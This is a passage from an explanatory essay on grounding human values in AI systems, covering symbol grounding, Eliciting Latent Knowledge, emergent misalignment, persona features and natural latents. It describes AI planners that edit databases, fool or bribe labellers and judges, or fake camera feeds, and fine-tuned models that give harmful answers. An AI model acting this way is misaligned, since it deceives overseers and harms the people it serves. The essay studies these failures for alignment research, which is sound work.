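All these translations start from the AI's states and assume that those states track the world. Tommer Argaman challenges this assumption by asking about a second symbol grounding problem, on the AI's side. Suppose again that the AI has the right map for "rich" but its variable for purchasing power follows a database. One plan has a 95% chance of actually making the person better off, so its expected value is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.6. Another plan edits the database and has an expected value of 9, because it is certain to change the variable. The AI picks the second plan, even if the database has been accurate every year until then.

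Argaman had also suggested a shortcut. If both the person's symbols and the AI's were grounded, perhaps we could require the utility function to reflect what people mean by "human values", expressed in the AI's symbols, without collecting partial preferences one by one. This is the same approach as in the Linear A example. It works well for "horse", but "human values" is even less definite than "rich", and Armstrong collects partial preferences because he doesn't think there is a finished set of values for the phrase to refer to.

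Both tasks involve the AI's state s, which has to track the world and serve as the input to the map, but checking them takes different kinds of evidence. Auditing the database or checking prices in shops could reveal that the variable for purchasing power tracks the wrong thing, while asking the person about hyperinflation could settle whether they meant purchasing power or rank.

Argaman observed that learning a game may ground an agent's symbols automatically, but this grounding covers only that game. If someone gives the agent a translated preference about something outside the game, the agent's training is no reason to expect that the relevant states track anything.

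## Using human language to point at the right concept

People's words already connect their concepts to the world, so designers might be able to use language instead of writing the map from an AI's states to human features by hand. Suppose they train a single model on sensor data and human text together, such as video of a city and everything its residents write about it. To predict the text from the video, the model has to connect phrases such as "a dangerous alley" with the scenes people describe that way. The designers could then type "a safe alley", see which internal states the phrase activates, and have the AI plan to bring about what those states represent.

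If this worked, it would achieve both kinds of grounding at once. The cameras would tie the model's states to actual alleys, and the words would pick out the states that match what people mean. In his 2019 comments on Armstrong's agenda, Steiner called this proposal "cheating" and argued that it would fail, though he allowed that some version might work in practice.

### Healthy people and healthy organs

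Steiner's argument builds on his worry that an AI trained only to predict people may end up using a more detailed description than the one people use to express their values. For example, someone can want to stay healthy without thinking about what each part of each cell should be doing. With enough data and computing power, a model might describe patients by the state of their tissues and have no variable for "healthy".

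Steiner thinks such a model would also treat new kinds of cases differently from people. With today's medicine, "healthy" and "has organs in such-and-such a state" apply to nearly the same people. In the future, someone who values being healthy might gladly become a cyborg, while someone who values a particular state of their organs would refuse. An AI that learned the description about organs would make no mistakes until the technology for becoming a cyborg arrived.

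A commenter replied that a lower-level model would be fine if the AI had found a good way to express people's values in that model's terms. This is a good point, because learning to predict text pushes a model towards finding one. To predict when people will write "healthy", a model that describes patients by their tissues needs some map from tissues to that word. However, this map predicts when people *write* "healthy", which isn't quite the same as when somebody is healthy.

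### Koalas and the people who label them

In an online discussion with the forum user John_Maxwell (*All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*), Wentworth argued that "koala" is a different concept from "the physical process that generates the label 'koala'", and that a model can often predict better by using the second concept.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 animal photos, and the people who labelled them mistook ten blurry wombats for koalas. A model that recognises koalas perfectly will disagree with those ten labels, while a model that predicts what the labellers would say can match all 1,000, so training will favour the second model. John_Maxwell replied that both models do equally well if the labels contain no mistakes. That is true, but the training score then gives no reason to prefer the one that recognises koalas.

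Wentworth thinks the difference matters much more for human values. An AI that planned to produce the label "human values satisfied" could do so by deceiving or bribing whoever writes the labels. John_Maxwell suggested pointing to what a committee of famous moral philosophers would endorse. Wentworth answered that a model trained to predict the committee would learn what the committee says, which is only a proxy for human values. Another participant, David Xu, added that people don't use the phrase "human values" consistently enough for a model to infer one fixed concept from it, which is less of a problem for "koala".

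Wentworth's ideal predictor would simulate people at the level of physics, so it would contain human values only in the sense that a person's atoms do. But he accepts that existing networks have far too little computing power for this and have to use more abstract concepts. He thinks the right level of abstraction for human values may well come naturally to a wide range of models. He worries that nobody can tell when a model has left this range, just as engineers who keep extending a design for a small wooden bridge don't know at what length it will fail.

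The argument about physics therefore tells us little about the models we have, and the argument about labels applies to them more directly. Learning that people mistake blurry wombats for koalas takes very little computing power, so a model could learn the labellers' habits long before it could simulate the labellers atom by atom.

### Learning a foreigner's values

The commenter on Steiner's post also objected that his argument proves too much. Every human brain encodes concepts in its own way, as Nick Bostrom describes in his book *Superintelligence*, yet visitors to a foreign country can learn the locals' values reasonably well if they make an honest effort.

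Steiner accepted the implication that people's values generalise differently too. People who agree about everyday cases can disagree completely about ideal societies or about trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. He also thought a visitor who could apply a foreigner's values to new situations would probably have learned the foreigner's concepts. A visitor who saw only a little of the foreigner's behaviour and couldn't talk to them would do much worse. He thought many value learning schemes put an AI in that position.

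The comparison between brains seems to confuse how a concept is stored with which objects it covers. Two people may store "tree" in different neurons and still apply the word to the same objects. Steiner worries about systems that group objects differently, which would be a problem even if their neurons matched perfectly. The visitor's success is also evidence for using language, since the visitor learns the foreigner's concepts by talking.

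Some experimental evidence supports the view that shared concepts help. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* reports that AI agents whose representations resemble people's can learn an individual's values more safely. The paper makes a theoretical prediction, tests it on human moral judgements, and extends the test to ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. This supports Steiner's claim that it matters how an AI divides up the world, but also suggests that designers could influence how it does so.

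The commenter's other main reply was that generalisation is a central problem for all of machine learning, so if building very capable AI requires algorithms that generalise well, those algorithms will also be available for learning values. Steiner answered that algorithms generalise because of knowledge that people build into them. For example, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, pushes the network towards smooth boundaries between categories. This helps with images because the boundaries between image categories are usually smooth.

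He also distinguished several things that "generalising well" can mean. Suppose a network learns to turn handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary. It might do very well on new handwriting of the same numbers and still fail on 33. In binary, 20 is 10100 and 33 is 100001, so a network with only five outputs couldn't represent the answer. People may also want an AI to do better than its examples, like a program that learns an Atari game from human players and then beats them. To learn values this way, an AI needs some idea of which parts of people's behaviour are mistakes. Steiner concluded that progress on new handwriting won't automatically bring progress on handling new numbers or outperforming the examples.

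The commenter suggested active learning, in which a system would find every reasonable way to generalise from its data, construct cases where these disagree, and ask people about them. For instance, it could ask whether a person with a mechanical heart can be healthy. Steiner doubted that people would answer reliably, because they sometimes say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. An AI that asked about whatever it was most uncertain of might also ask people the questions they find hardest and treat the answers as strong evidence.

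Steiner's objection is convincing for questions about the distant future, but less so for the question about the mechanical heart, which most people could answer sensibly. Active learning could therefore correct many differences between an AI's concepts and ours before anyone had to ask about utopias.

### Knowing what people value

Language models have since provided a partial test of the text-channel proposal. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 was evidence that one part of alignment is easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger worked on the risks of advanced AI at MIRI.

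Barnett defines value identification as specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as ordinary people do. An AI that understands human values is not enough, because it could lie about them or say nothing. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the example of someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. They wish for her to be further from the building's centre, but forget to say that she should also be alive and unhurt.

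Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what people intend rather than what they literally say. He inferred that it was probably on the way to identifying values about as well as a person does. He thought people would soon be able to simply ask a model that handles both images and text whether an outcome was good or bad.

According to Barnett, MIRI replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. Bensinger had made this point in the title of his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, but he argued that MIRI had presented both tasks as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares described a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom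 floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about.

Barnett also argues that people misremember Bensinger's essay. He says its genie cares about the goal its designers gave it and pursues that goal exactly, but doesn't care what they *meant* to give it. If so, a good function for judging outcomes would help a lot, because the designers could give the AI that function as its goal.

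Barnett seems right that GPT-4 weakens the case that text can't identify ordinary human concepts. GPT-4 was trained mostly to predict text, yet it can judge everyday outcomes in terms people understand, which is roughly what Steiner had doubted. But Barnett's evidence is informal and concerns familiar cases, where Steiner would also expect different concepts to lead to the same judgments. It shows that the model has something like the right concept available when someone asks, but very little about what would happen if a powerful system used that concept to plan.

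Byrnes, in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, describes one way to make use of such a model. A language model trained on human feedback would act as the judge, and a separate system would come up with plans that score well. The difficulty is that the planner searches for high scores, so it will also find the judge's mistakes. Suppose one terrible plan in every thousand fools the judge into rating it above all the good plans, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that a planner finds at least one such plan among n terrible plans is

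1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Terrible plans the planner considers | Chance that at least one fools the judge |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A person with the same error rate would seem very reliable in daily life, because nobody shows them thousands of terrible plans and acts on the one they like best. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to require much better than human judgement, which is fair if the question is whether a model has learned our concepts. But as a commenter on his post argued, whether the model's judgements are good enough to act on depends on how hard something else is searching for their flaws.

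### Supplying the missing assumptions

Armstrong later suggested that large language models could supply the normative assumptions needed to infer people's preferences from their behavior. If someone leaves their keys at home, we can use a model to infer that they probably forgot them, because its training text contains many descriptions of people treating such lapses as mistakes.

This is a more modest use of text than asking a model to define human values, because it requires only the ordinary judgements people make about one another, which are what text records best. It also makes the learning process depend on the model's judgements, including any prejudices it has absorbed about which people act foolishly.

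Armstrong added that the method works only on text, so someone would still have to make sure the words were grounded. An AI might say all the right things about human flourishing without meaning what we mean by "human" or "flourishing". A commenter replied that a capable enough model should learn what the words stand for, because text reflects the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals.

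Armstrong answered that even an AI with a correct map of the world will have a reason to change what its words mean if its goals are phrased in words. The goal "ensure human flourishing" becomes much easier to achieve if "flourishing" comes to mean "reporting high satisfaction". The commenter thought this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controls how to interpret it. Armstrong replied that the system pursuing the goal can manipulate or fool a separate interpreter. A planner could, for example, write glowing reports about a miserable city and send them to a language model that judges whether its residents are flourishing.

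So a model's words may start out well grounded and lose their connection to the world once something optimises for them. Separating the interpreter from the planner prevents the planner from changing what the words mean, but the interpreter then needs its own way to check the reports. In the example of the miserable city, a camera in the street would help more than a better understanding of the word "flourishing".

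### Insecure code

Experiments on emergent misalignment show more clearly how having a concept differs from acting on it. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in a 2025 study, which Giordani (2025) summarises in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. They took language models already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples, in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security vulnerabilities. Afterwards, the models also gave harmful and toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

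The control experiments matter most for interpreting this result:

| What the fine-tuning examples contained | Broad misalignment afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no good reason for it | Yes |
| The same insecure code, requested for teaching or research | No |
| Secure code | No |

The reason for the request mattered, which suggests that the models learned to write bad code and also represented what kind of assistant would write it. Someone who writes vulnerable code for a security class is being helpful, unlike someone who slips it into a customer's program.

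Giordani examined Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at three stages: after its original training on text and code, after its developers had trained it to follow instructions safely, and after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured how probable each version found a response in which the assistant says it wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The probability was low for the safety-trained model and much higher for the original and fine-tuned models. When completing "I wish I could", the safety-trained model favoured words such as "help" and "provide". The other two spread their predictions over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

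Giordani concludes that fine-tuning wore away the earlier safety training and let the original model's behaviour return. He also found a direction in the model's activations that responds both to insecure code and to harmful answers in general. Insecure code and a wish to kill people share almost no vocabulary, so this direction is evidence that the model represents something fairly abstract that they have in common.

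He then compared how the safety-trained model would learn from the same insecure code with and without an innocent reason. For each example, he calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would change the model's weights. Gradients within each set tended to be similar, but gradients from different sets were often unrelated or opposed. Giordani takes this as a sign that the model would learn different lessons from identical code.

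That much seems right, but "opposed" may exaggerate the difference, because he subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, where 1 means identical directions and −1 means opposite ones. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. So if the average covered both sets of examples, even a small consistent difference between them could look like complete opposition.

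### Villains in the training text

Two other studies suggest that fine-tuning weakens the safety training and also strengthens particular features. Both used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified the feature that most effectively steered a model towards misalignment. Researchers steer a model by increasing or decreasing a feature's activation while the model produces an answer. The training documents that activated this feature most strongly quoted morally questionable characters. The feature also responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a different character. The researchers therefore call it a "toxic persona" feature and interpret it as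 representing a type of character rather than a single trait.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared features in four open-weight models before and after misalignment fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering individual features made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

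These results fit both explanations, since the weakened features look like safety training eroding and the strengthened ones look like the model adopting a villain persona. Erosion alone doesn't easily explain why fine-tuning on secure code was harmless, because we might expect any narrow fine-tuning to erode earlier training. Giordani's comparison with the original model doesn't settle the question either, because that model was also trained on stories about villains. Strengthening a villain feature would therefore make the fine-tuned model resemble the original in his test.

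The steering results are evidence against the idea that a model trained to predict text will contain nothing that corresponds to a human moral category. Steering intervenes on the features, so the results show that the features affect what the model writes. The features also seem to come from ordinary human writing, as one would hope from the text-channel proposal.

Finding a feature that responds to morally questionable characters doesn't show that the model has *our* concept of good and bad. The feature might stand for "harmful to people" or for "what a villain would say". These occur together in most stories because villains talk about the harm they do. To separate them, researchers could show the model a well-meaning doctor who recommends a deadly treatment by mistake, and a villain who gives a stranger good directions. If the feature responded only to the villain, an AI that avoided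 activating it would avoid sounding like a villain but might still recommend the deadly treatment.

Fine-tuning on code, or changing the strength of a single feature, was enough to reverse how the models behaved. The models probably had a representation of harm throughout, and its influence on their answers changed. It is very unlikely that they forgot what harm is and relearned it when the researchers turned the feature back down. This is close to MIRI's point that knowing what people value doesn't guarantee acting on it, although the experiments concern what models write and don't show that they have lasting goals.

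### Training on written principles

Developers can also use language more directly by writing down how a model should behave. In constitutional training, which Bai and colleagues described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then learns from the rewrites. Later, the model judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and these judgements help determine its rewards.

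This is a version of the text-channel proposal that replaces the typed goal with a written principle, such as "choose the less harmful answer". The word "harmful" picks out whatever concept the model already associates with it, and training then makes the model's answers follow that concept. The method can therefore fail in two ways. The model might represent harm wrongly, and so approve of the deadly treatment both when it judges answers and when it gives them. Or it might represent harm correctly and give the harmful answer anyway.

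An experimenter could separate these failures by giving the same model two tasks. Suppose it correctly identifies 95 of 100 harmful answers when asked to judge them, but gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 similar questions. If it recognises 18 of those 20 as harmful, a missing concept can't explain most of its failures, and clearer definitions of harm would help little. If it defends 18 of them, the concept itself is the more likely problem.

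The emergent misalignment experiments don't show how well a written set of principles would hold up under further training. The developers of Giordani's model had aligned it mainly by training it on examples of good answers, without a list of principles. But principles also act through the model's weights, which further training can change even if the text of the principles stays the same.

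## Finding a human concept inside a trained network

A written principle works through whatever concept its words activate in a model. Researchers could instead look inside the network for the variable that represents the concept. If they found the variable that tracks whether a plan would hurt anybody, they could check its value before carrying out the plan, regardless of what the model wrote about the plan. But it is hard to distinguish this variable from another that nearly always agrees with it.

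### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), by imagining an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras, sensors and machinery. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out whichever actions lead to a video they would like.

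Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One series might stop a thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond and feed the camera a picture of it. Both predicted videos show a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow to work out what the camera would show afterwards. The problem of getting such information out of a model is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

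An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can give reliable answers only when they understand what happened, so they would train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. They would then hope that it also answers correctly in hard cases.

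Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator locates the diamond and checks which description fits. The human simulator instead uses the actions and the predicted video to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

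| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Answer people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and perfectly fakes the video | No | Yes | Yes |

The training data contains cases like the first three rows, where the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Adding the fourth row wouldn't help, because people would label it wrongly and the simulator would match their label. Labelling mistakes in the easy cases also favour the simulator, as they did with the wombats that people mistook for koalas.

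What a network learns depends on more than the training score. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so reading off its location might be simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first. They then considered many ways to improve the data or penalise the simulator, and for each one they found a possible case where it fails. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so a method that falls short of that standard might still work for most real networks.

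ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera, so the two videos are identical. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This counts against a pure simulator, but the proposal would also reward a reporter whose answers changed with an irrelevant fact, such as whether anyone had touched the camera's cable.

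ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Preference grounding requires the same kind of map. The diamond question is easier in one respect, because people can easily say what it means for a diamond to be in a vault but may never have decided what they mean by "rich".

### The reason for a correlation

ARC later tried to avoid training a reporter on people's answers. Its idea was to take a regularity in the sensor readings, find the reason for it inside the predictor, and check whether the same reason applies to a new case. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change at every step by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further right and one further down.

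Imagine scientists who know none of this but have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.0001%, of timesteps. The scientists see this pattern on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like.

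The scientists train a model that predicts the readings well. ARC supposes that this model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, simulates 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would report. The scientists then look for an argument that explains why the model produces so many of these A-B patterns. An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no connection between A and B. A better one adds two events:

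1. The five cells of a glider appear at the start, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
2. Nothing gets in the glider's way, so it passes A and reaches B 100 steps later.

This predicts patterns on roughly 0.004% of timesteps, which is much closer to 0.01%. It also provides a way to detect gliders without anyone having to label them. When a new A-B pattern appears, the scientists check whether both events happened in the model. If so, a glider caused the pattern, and if not, something else did.

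Things other than gliders may also cause the pattern. ARC supposes that gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation and that acorns, small configurations that expand as they develop, explain the rest. The scientists could require an explanation to account for at least 99.9% of the correlation, and flag a new case as suspicious if *any* explanation that meets this threshold fails to cover it. An explanation that mentions only gliders meets the threshold, so the method flags cases caused by acorns.

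This is a new answer to the disjunction problem, but it depends on the threshold. In the farmer's case, horses caused 99% of the occurrences of "horse", and cows in the dark caused the rest. At a threshold of 99.9%, every acceptable explanation would have to include some of the cows. At 98%, an explanation could leave out the cows, but it could also leave out a rare breed of horse.

The method also flags some real gliders as anomalies. In the Game of Life, a structure called a glider gun produces one glider after another, but the scientists' argument covers only gliders that form at the start. ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of both readings, though it is unsure whether this will work. The glider that passes A and then reaches B comes later in the causal chain than the gun that produced it. Causal theories of reference face the same problem at the other end of the chain,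 where the word "horse" might refer to the pattern on the retina instead of the horse. A second sensor helps rule out causes at both ends, because the signal inside sensor A doesn't cause B to fire, and the gun isn't the latest cause of both readings.

In the vault example, the method would look for the reason the cameras normally all show the diamond, which is that light from the diamond reaches all of them. If the predictor's output is that they will all show it because somebody has hacked them, the reason is different. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to use this difference to separate predictions that the diamond will actually remain from predictions that it will only appear to.

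### A prime number and a good imitation

The plan assumes that one can tell from a predictor's calculations which reason applies. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example that casts doubt on this. Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime picks a smaller number a and checks whether

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

meaning that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself.

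The test therefore gives the same result for two different reasons, and nothing in its calculation shows which one applied. Someone who used it to search for a prime with some rare extra property might get a Carmichael number instead. In ARC's analogy, a predictor might forecast smiling faces on camera both when people are happy and when somebody has tampered with the camera. If it had no internal variable that distinguished these cases, a reporter or a probe would have nothing to find.

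There are better tests for primes. When you divide by a prime, only 1 and −1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1. 67 × 67 = 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Miller–Rabin test looks for numbers like 67. But mathematicians used Fermat's test for a long time before they had a fast, reliable way to exclude Carmichael numbers, so a network might also learn only the weaker test.

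ARC's author knew of no clear case where two different mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently. But he put only about a 20% chance on some formal version of the claim that they can always be told apart efficiently being both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The vault seems an easier case than prime numbers, since predicting the fake video requires calculating what the thief does. But a predictor could learn to produce realistic videos of diamonds without representing the rest of the room in much detail.

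### When two agents must share a variable

Finding a human concept in a network would be easier if networks tended to learn the same concepts as people. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, because the environment makes some summaries of it more useful than others. Wentworth, who set out the pointers problem, has since proved a result that makes part of the hypothesis precise.

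Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain these predictions with completely different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell call Alice's variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Alice knows Λᴬ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λᴬ) = P(X₁ | Λᴬ) P(X₂ | Λᴬ).
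- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λᴬ, so H(Λᴬ | X₁) = H(Λᴬ | X₂) = 0.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of gas in a sealed container. You can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring either portion. Once you know the temperature, learning the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion gives you almost no further information about those in the other.

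Now suppose a coin is equally likely to be weighted to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. Alice's latent variable is which way the coin is weighted. Given the weighting, the tosses are independent, so mediation holds exactly. If X₁ and X₂ are single tosses, either one leaves her with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the weighting, so redundancy fails badly. But if they are separate batches of ten tosses, either batch leaves only about 0.0027 bits, and the weighting is very nearly a natural latent.

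Bob might think about the coin quite differently, for example in terms of where its centre of mass lies. The theorem says that if Λᴬ is a natural latent and Λᴮ also satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's:

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = 0

Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of Alice's. This is because X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, so it is information they share, and any variable that makes them independent must contain everything they share. If Alice's variable is only approximately redundant and Bob's mediates exactly, the remaining uncertainty is at most twice the redundancy error. For the weighted coin, this is about 0.0054 bits.

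Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that holds whatever variable Bob uses, her variable has to be a natural latent. Bob could use a complete record of X₁ as his variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given that record. It must then be possible to work out Alice's variable from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch of tosses still leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

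The guarantee covers only the existence of a translation, not how to find it or how complicated it is. If Bob's variable is the complete record of one batch, the translation has to count the heads itself. Researchers can attach either a direct translator or a human simulator to the same internal states, so knowing that those states determine where the diamond is doesn't tell them which reporter they have. The guarantee also requires the agents to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and for many choices of X₁ and X₂ no natural latent exists.

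### Whether the things people value are natural

The location of a diamond probably meets the conditions well, since several cameras each show it and it explains why they agree. "Horse" and "person" probably do too. For example, seeing a horse's head is usually enough to predict the hooves.

"Healthy" is less promising. Suppose X₁ is a thorough examination of someone's heart and X₂ an examination of their kidneys. Redundancy fails because a person with a perfect heart may have failing kidneys, so the heart examination alone can't show that they are healthy. Many things people value have this form. For example, seeing one quiet street isn't enough to tell that everyone in a city is safe. These concepts may still be built from natural ones, such as "person" and "alive". If so, researchers could translate the parts and combine them as people do.

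"Fair" raises a different problem, because two people may agree on exactly who will get what and still disagree about whether the division is fair. The theorem applies to variables that explain what agents observe, and a judgement of fairness may not explain any observation apart from what people say about it.

Even a concept that approximately meets the conditions may differ from the human one in a damaging way. The errors in the theorem are averages over the situations the agents expect. Suppose "has a lot of money" and "can buy a lot" differ in only one year in a thousand, when there is hyperinflation. Knowing one then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other, much less than the 0.12 bits in Carol's example. By this measure they are almost the same variable, but an AI that could cause hyperinflation might have a reason to make them differ.

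So natural latents are a good reason to expect that researchers can find many of the building blocks of human values in a network, but a weaker reason to expect a single variable for "good", or one that stays accurate when a planner searches for exceptions.

### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that the representations of vision and language models grew more similar as the models improved. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of this growing similarity was an artefact of the measurements.

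They gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared 204 pairs of models. One measure, linear CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. Another finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and calculates the fraction that match, so an item with four matching neighbours scores 0.4.

Larger models can score higher on CKA by chance, because their vectors have more dimensions. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so larger models get more chances at a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the best match. This gave a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffles would exceed. They then converted each real score s to

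(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or to 0 if s was below the threshold. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

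*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes the choice between neighbours and the whole set of items with the choice between connections and exact distances. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole set but ignores distances, and it also tended to rise with model size. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the neighbour measure was 0.968.

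They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. With a tolerant setting, the neighbour measure kept 85.6% of its original value and the whole-set measure 83.0%. With a stricter one, the measures kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Some fall was inevitable under the stricter setting, because a 3% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 5%. The rise with model size also weakened as the requirement became stricter, which is more telling than the fall itself.

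These studies are good evidence that different networks group things in similar ways, which is much of what is needed to find "horse" in an unfamiliar network. They are weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis as a claim about all minds, because people wrote the text and took most of the pictures that these models learned from. Two models that agree about 1,024 ordinary pictures could also still treat a case such as hyperinflation differently.

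In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the shared structure to translate embeddings from one model's space to another's. An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text, and different models' embeddings of the same text are not directly comparable. The researchers trained their system without any examples of the same text in both spaces, and without access to the model that produced the original vectors. The translations were close to the target model's own embeddings, even between models with different designs and training data. Someone who obtained only a database of vectors could translate them and learn sensitive facts about the documents behind them.

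This is a practical version of deciphering Linear A without a bilingual inscription. It shows that the relations among the vectors are enough to match two spaces, at least when both come from models trained on human text. A translation from one text model to another would also preserve any mistake the two share.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

Researchers usually look for a particular concept with a probe. Suppose they train one for "the diamond is in the vault" and test it on 10,000 recordings it hasn't seen, five of which contain perfectly faked video. A probe that actually detects whether the video shows a diamond would get only those five wrong and score 99.95% accuracy. If the faked videos also fooled the people who labelled the recordings, that probe would score 100%, and one that correctly tracked the diamond would score 99.95%.

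More generally, if a concept and a proxy differ in a fraction δ of the test cases, a perfect probe for the proxy detects the concept with accuracy 1 − δ. When δ is zero, no amount of similar test data can distinguish the two. Test accuracy is also weak evidence of how accurate the probe will be on plans that an AI picks because the probe scores them highly, since most of those plans could involve faked video.

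Intervening on the variable shows that the network uses it, but not whether it represents the diamond's location or its image on screen, since both are useful for prediction. If it represents the location, altering it should also change the predicted reading of a scale under the pedestal, which should stay the same if it represents only the image. Researchers could also test the probe in simulated vaults where they know the diamond's location and fake the video themselves. The probe would have to give the right answer in cases that fool a viewer, although success would show only that it can handle the kinds of fakery the researchers had thought of.

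### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found variables without training a probe on labelled examples. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from each word (strictly, each token) in a model's vocabulary and finds the direction in its activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. For layer ℓ, it calculates

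J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

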